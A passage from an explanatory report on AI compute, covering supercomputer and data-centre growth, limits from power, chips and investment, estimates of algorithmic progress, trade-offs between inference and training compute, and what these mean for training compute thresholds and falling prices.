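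Owning compute is also different from using it. Five large cloud and internet companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs. SpaceXAI has since agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, so adding owners' totals to users' totals would count those chips twice.

### AI supercomputers and the largest data centres

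For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, each on a single campus and with at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading system of its time. They estimate that the dataset covers 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. Coverage is better for the leading systems, as the dataset includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs.

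For the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened, Pilz and colleagues found these yearly growth rates:

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit FLOP/s) | 2.5× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× |
| Power | 2.0× |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× |

The estimated growth rate depends on the starting date. Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the leader in early 2019, was unusually large for its time. Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had over 50 times Summit's performance, which implies growth of only about 1.9-fold a year. (A footnote in the paper overstates Summit's performance tenfold, but the ratio in the text is right.) Pilz and colleagues can't tell whether the largest early systems were exceptional or whether their data miss similar systems from the following years.

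Growth of 2.5-fold a year in supercomputer compute is compatible with growth of four- to fivefold a year in training compute. Companies' own systems grew faster than public ones, at 2.7-fold a year. Multiplying 2.7 by 1.4 for longer training runs and 1.1 for better utilisation gives training compute growth of about 4.2-fold a year.

The record for a single site has since risen faster. Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months since August 2024. By November 2026 the largest known data centre was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If the record had grown 2.5-fold a year from the 200,000 chips of early 2025, it would have reached only about a million.

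Planned sites suggest slower growth. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, whereas at the recent pace the largest site would have about 6 million by then. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so outsiders probably already know of most sites that could be the largest by that date, though companies could still expand a site or speed up its construction.

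### What could slow growth

The length of training runs may reach a limit first. Run times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but a run that lasts too long will be overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. If run times then stopped growing and nothing made up the difference, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold. Epoch AI also estimates that longer runs supplied a third of the growth, in which case the rate would fall to 2.9-fold. Developers could compensate by using more chips, but they would then reach the other limits sooner.

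Pilz and colleagues worried most about power. If their trends continued, the leading system in June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial site uses. The power trend has held so far. Doubling every year from the 300 megawatts of Colossus in March 2025 gives about 950 megawatts by November 2026, and the largest data centres were approaching a gigawatt. Companies could also split a training run between several sites, which would make the power available at any one site less important.

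Epoch AI concluded in March 2026 that memory and packaging (the step that joins memory and processor into one unit) had limited chip production in 2025 more than the processors themselves did. Compute was still scarce that spring, with prices per chip-hour up about 30 per cent since the start of the year. But production has kept growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Across all AI chips, the computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

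Money looks like the harder limit over several years. The largest cloud companies have been increasing capital spending by about 70 per cent a year, and performance per dollar has improved by about 49 per cent a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales. But total AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course in June 2026 to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. Beyond that point they would need savings, loans or new investors.

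OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. In an example from Epoch AI, they start with 20 per cent of the world stock and grow fourfold a year while the stock triples annually, which brings their share to about 80 per cent within five years. World capacity grew only 2.6-fold in the latest year of data. If it kept growing at that rate and the two companies still grew fourfold a year, they would reach 80 per cent in a little over three years.

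After that, fourfold annual growth would require investment to rise about 2.7-fold a year, even with chips improving at the recent rate. Investment of $1 trillion would have to reach about $7 trillion two years later, or about 7 per cent of today's world output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Without that speedup, flat spending would still add chips to the stock for years, and each new generation would do more per dollar.

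## How much do better algorithms change what compute buys?

Researchers keep finding better network designs, training methods and data, so the same number of operations produces a better model than it used to. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calculates that this amounts to a two- to fivefold improvement a year. Counting operations does not capture this improvement, and estimates of its speed differ by more than a factor of ten.

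### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency means how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. To compare two methods, researchers choose a level that both can reach and divide the compute that each one needs:

compute-equivalent gain = C_old / C_new

A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much compute. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder* (2026) uses this ratio to compare two ways of feeding images to a language model. The comparison uses models of 11 sizes and the same training data for both methods.

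Effective compute restates a training run in terms of older methods:

effective compute = physical compute × compute-equivalent gain since a reference year

Suppose methods have become three times as efficient since 2024. A training run that uses 10^25 FLOP today then has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 terms, because 2024 methods would have needed that much to produce an equally good model. The effective compute figure is usually a guess, since developers don't train huge models with outdated methods.

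The definition also fails for distillation, as Ho points out. A student model can match an existing teacher with far less compute, which looks like a large efficiency gain. But if the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation with another 10^25 FLOP won't produce a model better than any that exists, because there is no better teacher to learn from.

### Adding time to a scaling law

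Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on a few standard bodies of text. They took a scaling law with separate terms for parameters and data, and let both become more valuable each year:

L = E + A / (N × e^(g₁t))^α + B / (D × e^(g₂t))^β

N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as in the 6ND formula, E is the lowest achievable loss, and t is the number of years since a reference year. The other letters are constants to be fitted. Since compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows by a factor of e^(g₁ + g₂) a year on top of any growth in physical compute.

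In their preferred fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement a year (1.8 to 6.3), which most writers round to three. With updated data, the interval for yearly improvement later widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

Small differences in the rate of algorithmic progress become large over a decade. A halving time of 8.4 months gives a gain of about 7,400-fold over nine years. Ho and colleagues estimated the gain from 2014 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold, based on their ten best-fitting versions of the scaling law. They warned that their data contain no direct evidence of a gain of even 10,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it contributed more than better methods did.

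Models grew while methods improved, so a statistician can attribute much of the progress to either cause and still fit the data. The fitted law also assumes that every developer's methods are equally good at any given time, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could raise or lower the estimated growth rate substantially, and Ho accepts that the true rate might be as much as nine times lower.

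### Inferring the rate from benchmark scores

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate size from method by looking at models that differ only in size. They first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability number for each model. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Meta trained each generation of its Llama models in several sizes with the same recipe, so differences within a generation show the effect of compute alone. Three generations, with four models in each, gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models that developers had not distilled from others, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain is therefore e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

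This estimate rests on only 12 models. The Llama 2 models alone give a rate of fourfold a year, the Llama 3.1 models alone give twentyfold, and the full range is from no improvement to fiftyfold. The Llama 3.1 models have a low k, meaning compute improved them relatively little, which leaves more of the industry's progress to be explained by better methods. Ho and colleagues don't know why k is so low for that generation. Their central estimate rises to ninefold if they track the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models.

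### Catching up with existing models

Another approach measures how quickly others can match an existing model with less compute. Aaron Scher wrote *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) for the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis calculates by averaging ten benchmarks. For each score level, Scher listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them.

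The median line falls 16-fold a year, and individual lines range from twofold to 30,000-fold. An average that gives more weight to levels with better data falls about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, Scher estimates a 20-fold fall a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model performed better with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed for a given level of performance would fall 40-fold in a year. However, the newer model uses more compute to run because it reasons at length before it answers, and this offsets some of the saving in training compute.

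Estimating algorithmic progress by comparing the training compute of models with similar performance is very sensitive to timing. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and, by one estimate, a fifth of the training compute. At a yearly rate, that would be a 5^12-fold, or roughly 244-million-fold, reduction in compute. The gap arose because xAI used a lot of compute to reach a level that OpenAI could reach with less, not because anyone made fivefold progress in a month.

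Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that wasteful models like these accounted for Scher's result. Scher reran the analysis without Grok and the largest Llama 3.1 model. The average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew the claim. Shah still thinks the figures are too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, but agrees that threefold a year is too low an estimate for catching up.

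Scher and Shah also forecast how much compute it would take to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its release. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher expected 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, and Shah expected 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold reduction.

### Gains that grow with scale

All these estimates give a single rate for models of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that no such rate exists, because the most important improvements save more compute in larger models.

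They began with ablations, removing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the improvements they tested cut compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual savings would give a total of 21.7-fold, but together the improvements cut compute only 7.9-fold, because some of them overlap. Even with generous estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better data, the total stayed below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

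They then compared LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with transformers, the attention-based design that replaced it, at several model sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes larger models.

The gap between two methods grows with compute when their scaling laws have different exponents. Ignoring the loss floor, suppose loss falls as C^−0.05 with the old method and C^−0.06 with the new one. The compute-equivalent gain is proportional to C^(0.06/0.05 − 1), or C^0.2, so each tenfold increase in the new method's compute multiplies the gain by about 1.6. Over five orders of magnitude, the gain grows tenfold with no further change to either method.

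Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers cuts the compute needed 352-fold. Training on more data for a given model size, as Hoffmann and others found in 2022 that developers should, cuts it another 3.7-fold, and all other improvements cut it 2.6-fold. Together these gains come to about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two improvements depend on scale, and they account for 88 per cent of the total gain in logarithmic terms. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period might be only 20-fold, which is less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in ten years.

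This is a good explanation of why small experiments find so little progress, but the large figures are uncertain. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes a total gain of 6,930-fold from what appears to be an earlier version of the same work, so the estimate seems to have halved in revision. Estimates of the transformer's value also vary. The 2024 scaling law put it at about sevenfold, while Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts it at 10- to 50-fold at large scale.

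If most gains depend on scale, part of the apparent algorithmic progress over time comes from bigger compute budgets. A slowdown in compute growth would then slow algorithmic progress too. Ho finds the argument suggestive but incomplete, because models have recently improved without much growth in training compute. Better data seems a more likely reason for those improvements.

### How much of the progress is data?

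In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, the researcher Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. Developers used to train on lightly filtered web pages, but now they filter heavily, adjust the mixture of sources and add synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. The scaling law fitted in 2024 can't separate the effect of these changes from that of better use of the same data.

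In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public data sets, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025 and up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given average score on ten fairly easy tests 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, compared with the 44-fold gain that would result if the two savings multiplied.

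The result supports Millidge for small models. It may not hold for large ones, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text and need so much text that strict filtering would force them to repeat the same material many times. Patel and Han also suggest that their measure misses one way recipes matter. Many innovations make large training runs possible by keeping them stable or fitting them into memory, but save little compute in a small run.

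### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | What it compares | Improvement per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training compute for a given loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a given capability number | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher | Least compute for a given index score, 2023–2025 | 16× (median), 60× (weighted) | 2–200× |
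| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1× | Not given as a rate |
| Patel and Han | Small models with recipes and data from 2019 and 2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |

The low figures cover pre-training only. The benchmark-based figures include some post-training, though few developers publish enough about post-training compute for anyone to measure its contribution properly. Scher's figures also include distillation and synthetic data from stronger models, which is reasonable when the question is how fast others can catch up. Prices for a given capability have fallen even faster, partly because hardware has become cheaper and smaller models cost less to run.

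The choice of reference model can determine whether algorithms appear to improve at all. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The developer's efficiency improves by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't improve relative to ordinary transformers, because the mixture-of-experts models have a constant twofold advantage over them. A fast historical rate therefore doesn't guarantee that next year's methods will be more efficient than this year's.

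Controlled experiments at frontier scale would settle much of this, but they are extremely expensive. To find out what a set of improvements is worth at 10^26 FLOP, a company would have to pay for at least one more run of similar size with methods it knows are worse. Companies experiment on smaller models instead, and few publish the results.

A single rate with a narrow interval would therefore be misleading. Ho's best guess for the rate, counting all training compute including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Ho also says the guess might change from day to day.

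### What a 2024 capability costs two years later

If a capability initially takes C FLOP and the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a developer needs C / g^t FLOP after t years. The table applies this formula to a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2024. It assumes that each H100 performs 400 trillion operations per second, as in Meta's Llama 3.1 run, and rents for $2 per hour.

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed in 2026 | H100-hours | Rental cost |
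|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $139 million |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.7 million | $15 million |
| 6× | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.9 million | $3.9 million |
| 16× | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 270,000 | $540,000 |

If algorithms improve threefold a year, training the model would still be too expensive for most universities, and the model would still be just above the EU's compute threshold. It would be well below the threshold at the two faster rates. At 16-fold a year, a small company could afford the final training run, although experiments, data and staff would cost extra.

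These figures are less certain than they look, because two years of compounding squares any error in the rate. The 2024 study's interval of 1.8 to 6.3 gives a range of 2.5 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At the highest rate, 60-fold a year, the final run would need 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP and cost about $39,000, which is hard to believe.

By the same arithmetic, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute and a fixed budget can match today's best model only once methods have improved 100-fold. That takes 4.2 years if methods improve threefold a year, 2.6 years at sixfold and 1.7 years at 16-fold. The 16-fold rate is plausible only if the developer can learn from the leader's model, for instance by training on its outputs.

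### Why the largest developers gain too

Better algorithms don't by themselves close the gap between large and small developers, since the large ones can use them too. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, and a leading developer's physical compute grows fivefold, its effective compute grows 15-fold a year. After two years, the old capability needs a ninth of the compute it did, while the leader has 225 times as much effective compute as before. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better algorithms would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year at constant compute. Frontier capability has been rising by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

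If the gains from better methods grow with scale, those methods widen the gap between developers with more compute and those with less. In the example with exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, a developer with 100 times as much physical compute as a rival also gains 2.5 times as much from the new method, so it has 250 times as much effective compute. The larger developer can also discover such methods more easily, because some of them show little benefit in small experiments.

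Secret methods can help either richer or poorer developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development* (2026) separates improvements shared across the industry from those specific to one developer. Shared improvements raised efficiency only 7.5-fold over the period studied, while compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold. But the compute needed for a given capability differed by up to 61-fold between developers, so a company with unusually good methods could beat a much richer one. Shared, private and model-specific improvements together reduced the compute needed for modest capabilities by up to 8,000-fold.

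Forecasts of when a small group could train a model as good as an existing one should therefore start from catch-up rates. Using them to predict the next frontier model would overstate progress, because catch-up rates include the benefit of learning from a model someone has already built.

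## Can inference compute replace training compute?

A training compute figure can understate what a model can do, partly because methods have improved and partly because users can now have a trained model use far more compute on each answer. This extra inference compute can make up for less training, but only within limits, and much more effectively for some tasks than for others.

### More computation per answer

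Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the computation needed for an answer grows with the number of tokens the model writes. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer, which lets it break a problem into parts and correct its mistakes. If it writes 20,000 tokens where an ordinary model with the same number of parameters writes 500, it does at least 40 times as much computation. Users can also have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt.

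The link between training compute and ability is now weaker, because the same trained model can get a wide range of scores depending on how much compute it uses per answer. On OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model, accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rises from around 20 to around 80 per cent when the compute per answer grows a hundredfold, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

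The extra computation can still be much smaller than the training run. Training a model with 90 billion parameters on 1.85 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP. A 1,000-token answer from that model takes 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP, so 10,000 attempts at the same question take 1.8 × 10^18. That is about five hours on one H100 running at a tenth of its peak rate, or $10 at $2 an hour. It would take about half a million such questions to use as much compute as the training run. Someone with a few important problems can therefore afford 10,000 times more inference on each, but a company couldn't offer that to millions of users.

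### Ord's two arguments

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord gave two arguments that more inference could "derail the current paradigm" of governing AI through training compute thresholds. He put the conclusion more mildly in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, his revised version for the research institute GovAI that October.

The first argument is that someone can raise a model's capability after its developer has finished training it. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. Ord estimates that each tenfold increase in inference compute has the same effect as 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute, so a 10,000-fold increase would match about 80 to 10,000 times more. The example assumes 1,000. It also assumes that performance keeps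 improving throughout that increase, although Ord acknowledges that current techniques often reach a plateau that no amount of extra inference can overcome.

If a model needs 100 times as much inference as an equally capable model that relied on more pre-training, its owner can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. Ord therefore thinks the first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers do, which would give policymakers and safety researchers some time to study them. A thief would also find such a model less useful for work that requires many copies, but no less useful for a single dangerous task.

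Ord's second argument is that developers can use inference to train a better model. They let a model work on problems at length, train a new model to give equally good answers without the extra work, and repeat the process with the new model. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way over about 1,160 rounds. With search, the final version had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185, far above the best humans, who were in the low 3,000s. Without search it still reached 3,055, because its network had learned much of what earlier searches had found.

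It is unclear whether this can work as well for language models. A game of Go has a clear winner, but a developer often has no reliable way to check an essay or a business plan. Each round might also require a larger model or bring less improvement than the last. Ord notes that no company had visibly succeeded with the method on language models by late 2025.

A training compute total never includes extra inference after release, but it can include inference that produces training data if the counting rule covers it. Ord thinks the most important consequence of using inference to produce training data may be faster progress towards artificial general intelligence. A company could also improve an internal model through many rounds before anyone outside knew, so policymakers might not notice that progress had sped up.

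### How much inference replaces how much training?

Before reasoning models existed, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, studied several ways to exchange one kind of compute for the other. They estimated that, for most language tasks, a developer could save about one order of magnitude of training compute by using one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute. For tasks that involve a sequence of reasoning steps, or that divide into easier parts, two to three orders of magnitude more inference compute could save about two orders of magnitude of training compute.

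Villalobos and Atkinson's most favourable estimate was for tasks whose solutions are easy to check, where five to six orders of magnitude more inference compute could save three to four orders of magnitude of training compute. They had seen this only in programming problems and formal mathematical proofs. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and over 99 per cent after 500. A program that tests each answer can then pick out a correct one. Without such a test, the user has 500 answers and no good way to choose between them. In that case, Villalobos and Atkinson found that repeated attempts could replace only about one order of magnitude of training compute.

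These savings don't simply add up when a developer combines techniques, because the techniques often help in the same way. Villalobos and Atkinson thought combinations could usually save at most two to three orders of magnitude.

Companies also do the opposite, training a small model for longer so that it costs less to run. In an example from Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, a company has used 10^26 FLOP on training and 10^26 on inference. With another 10^26 FLOP, it could double its output either by running twice as many copies or by training a model that is twice as efficient. The efficiency gain applies to every later answer, so extra training suits a company with many users. For this reason, Villalobos and Atkinson expected widely used models to be cheap to run. They also expected that more capable versions using more inference would exist but not be available at scale.

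Reinforcement learning may be a much less efficient replacement for inference. On OpenAI's o1 chart, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the AIME score only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Ord inferred that it would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference. Epoch AI doubts this figure because the chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axes, and because training methods have probably improved since.

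### A test on recent models

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested Ord's concerns during a fellowship at MIRI, the AI safety organisation. The analysis combined test results and token counts from Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. It covered four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (science), AIME 2025 (mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions from many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens used, averaged the ten best scores in each band, then repeated this for models with similar training compute.

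Scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off or fell. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. The post gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both values fall within the range Villalobos and Atkinson had estimated.

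The agreement is weaker than it looks, because Villalobos and Atkinson counted operations and Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens. A model with ten times the training compute usually has more parameters, so it uses more operations per token. If the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute, the larger model uses about 3.2 times as many operations per token. The smaller model would then need only about 4.5 times as many operations to process 14 times as many tokens, so inference would be a better replacement for training than the post suggests.

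The comparison also mixes the effect of training compute with that of release date. Ruiloba Portilla found that newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens. If the models with more training compute were also newer on average, some of their advantage came from better data and post-training. The comparison could also understate the effect of training compute, since many of the best small models are recent and learned from larger models. And because each band contains different models, a curve may fall because some weak models generate many tokens, even if the best model would improve with more.

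Comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b avoids much of this problem. OpenAI released both on the same day, and the larger model took about nine times as much compute to train. It scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, it also gained about five times as much from each additional token. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests how well models use tools to help customers. These rates are based on only two reasoning settings for each model, low and high.

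The larger model generally gained more from extra tokens on harder benchmarks. This suggests the opposite of Ruiloba Portilla's conclusion that inference replaces training most effectively on hard, long tasks. If a smaller model gains little from thinking longer about a hard problem, extra inference can't make up for its lack of training.

Diminishing returns appeared in every half-year period, although the number of tokens that models could use before their performance levelled off generally grew. The benefit of each additional token showed no consistent trend. The data come from single benchmark runs and exclude repeated attempts with a check on each answer, where Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest trade-offs between training and inference compute. The analysis therefore can't rule out Ord's example for programming or formal mathematics.

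### Do training thresholds survive?

Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training compute thresholds remain useful, because more training still improves results at any token budget. Ord also says regulators need not abandon them. Large models benefit from extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute.

In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi argues that training compute no longer reliably predicts what a deployed model can do. The main example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU's threshold, and matched o1's reported performance. This shows that a model well below the threshold could perform like a leading one. It doesn't isolate the effect of inference, because o1 also reasons at length and OpenAI has not published o1's training compute. DeepSeek may have trained its model more efficiently.

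Caparelli Piochi also points out that an agent (a model that works through a task with tools) may call the model hundreds of times, and says that total inference can far exceed training compute. This can be true when inference is added up across all users, but it is very unlikely for a single task. 500 calls to the 90-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, each processing 100,000 tokens, take about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the training run.

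In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that the EU and US thresholds ignore inference, and describes them as useful for a first screening but not sufficient. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice does require developers to account for inference compute. But those duties are for the most advanced models, so the code is little help with a model that goes unnoticed because its training compute is low.

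Whether a training compute threshold is still useful therefore depends on its purpose. It can still identify the models most likely to be the strongest of their time, but it can't guarantee that every model below it lacks a given ability. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that a model trained with just under 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^25 on most language tasks, and one trained with 10^27 or more on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Breaking into a computer may be such a task, since an attacker can try an exploit and see whether it works. The lack of a guarantee matters most for proposals like MIRI's, which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP to stop dangerous models from existing at all.

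### Measuring inference

Tokens per task are the easiest measure to collect, because providers already count them for billing, but the total can be misleading. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) examined programming tasks at the list prices of the model Kimi K3. With low reasoning effort, 90 per cent of the tokens were cached input, meaning earlier text whose stored results the model could reuse, but they made up only 27 per cent of the cost. The model's output was less than 4 per cent of the tokens and 54 per cent of the cost. A token count is therefore useful only if it separates new input, cached input and output.

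FLOP per task would allow fairer comparisons between models of different sizes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the operations for each token as

2 × N + 2 × (k + v) × context length × heads × layers

N is the number of active parameters. The second part is the compute used by attention, which a model divides among several "heads" in each layer. k and v are the lengths of the lists of numbers that each head uses. A developer can multiply the result by the number of tokens the model processed, excluding cached ones. Outsiders can do the same for an open model, but not for a closed one whose design is secret.

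Cost per completed task is closer to what a user cares about. It is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate, if the user can recognise a success. On one software repair task in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, the model succeeded 47 per cent of the time with low reasoning effort and 99 per cent with high effort. High effort is cheaper per repair if an attempt costs less than about 2.1 times as much as a low-effort attempt. Anyone with access to the model and a way to check the results can measure cost per completed task. But this cost, like the price of a chip, includes the seller's profit.

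Total deployment compute measures how much people use AI and has little to do with how well a model performs one task. Providers could calculate it from their own records, but outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40 per cent of the world's supply at the end of 2025, could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second when running a model like Kimi K2.6. The range is 40-fold because output depends on how much text the model reads for each request. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people use has been growing about tenfold a year.

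The number of copies that can run at once follows from the same figures. Epoch AI assumed that each user needs at least 35 tokens a second, so those chips could serve up to about 570 million users with short requests but only 14 million with very long ones. Operators can also measure capacity directly. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays real programming sessions and adds agents until the system can no longer give each one a set speed. Dividing the highest number of agents supported at that speed by the chips' power use gives agents per megawatt. An analyst could multiply this by a data centre's power capacity, after allowing for cooling and other equipment, to estimate how many agents it could run. The estimate would apply only to that model, speed and kind of work.

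Counting a fleet's H100-equivalents is a poor substitute for such a test. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Why the price series disagree

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) follows the list price of a token, while *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tries to follow the price of a completed task of constant quality. Other series track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, and the results are very different:

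| Series | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* | Median list price per token, 2023–2026 | About 4-fold |
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Price per token for a given performance | 9- to 900-fold |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Cost of output tokens to reach a given score on a set of tests | 73-fold (median) |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Total cost of reaching a given capability | 5- to 10-fold |
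| *The Price of Intelligence* | Quality-adjusted price per completed task, from April 2025 | No clear direction |

The price of a token and the cost of a result can move in opposite directions. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million for the same score. Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year, so the price per token must have nearly tripled.

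Ruiloba Portilla's 73-fold rate is very uncertain. Giving more weight to the better-fitted trends raises it to 32,000-fold, mostly because o1 was so expensive when it came out. Leaving out the performance level that o1 distorts reduces it to 27-fold. The calculation also ignores the cost of input, which was almost half the total for the programming tasks on Kimi K3.

*The Price of Intelligence* is not good evidence that prices have stopped falling. Its central estimate is that prices rose, but the uncertainty range runs from a substantial fall to a steep rise. Two thirds of the observations combine an earlier month's price with a token count from July or August 2026, and the series includes only 14 of the 87 models that offered the lowest cost for their quality.

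Epoch AI's 5- to 10-fold rate is the most useful of these for planning because it accounts for changes in both token prices and token counts, though Epoch AI calls it very rough. It applies to abilities that already exist. The best available answer can become more expensive over the same period, as new models become able to use longer reasoning. If a model can first do a task for $50,000, a tenfold fall each year would bring the cost to $500 after two years. A regulator may therefore have only those two years before almost anyone can afford an ability that was initially limited to well-funded groups.

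## How do compute figures enter forecasts of transformative AI?

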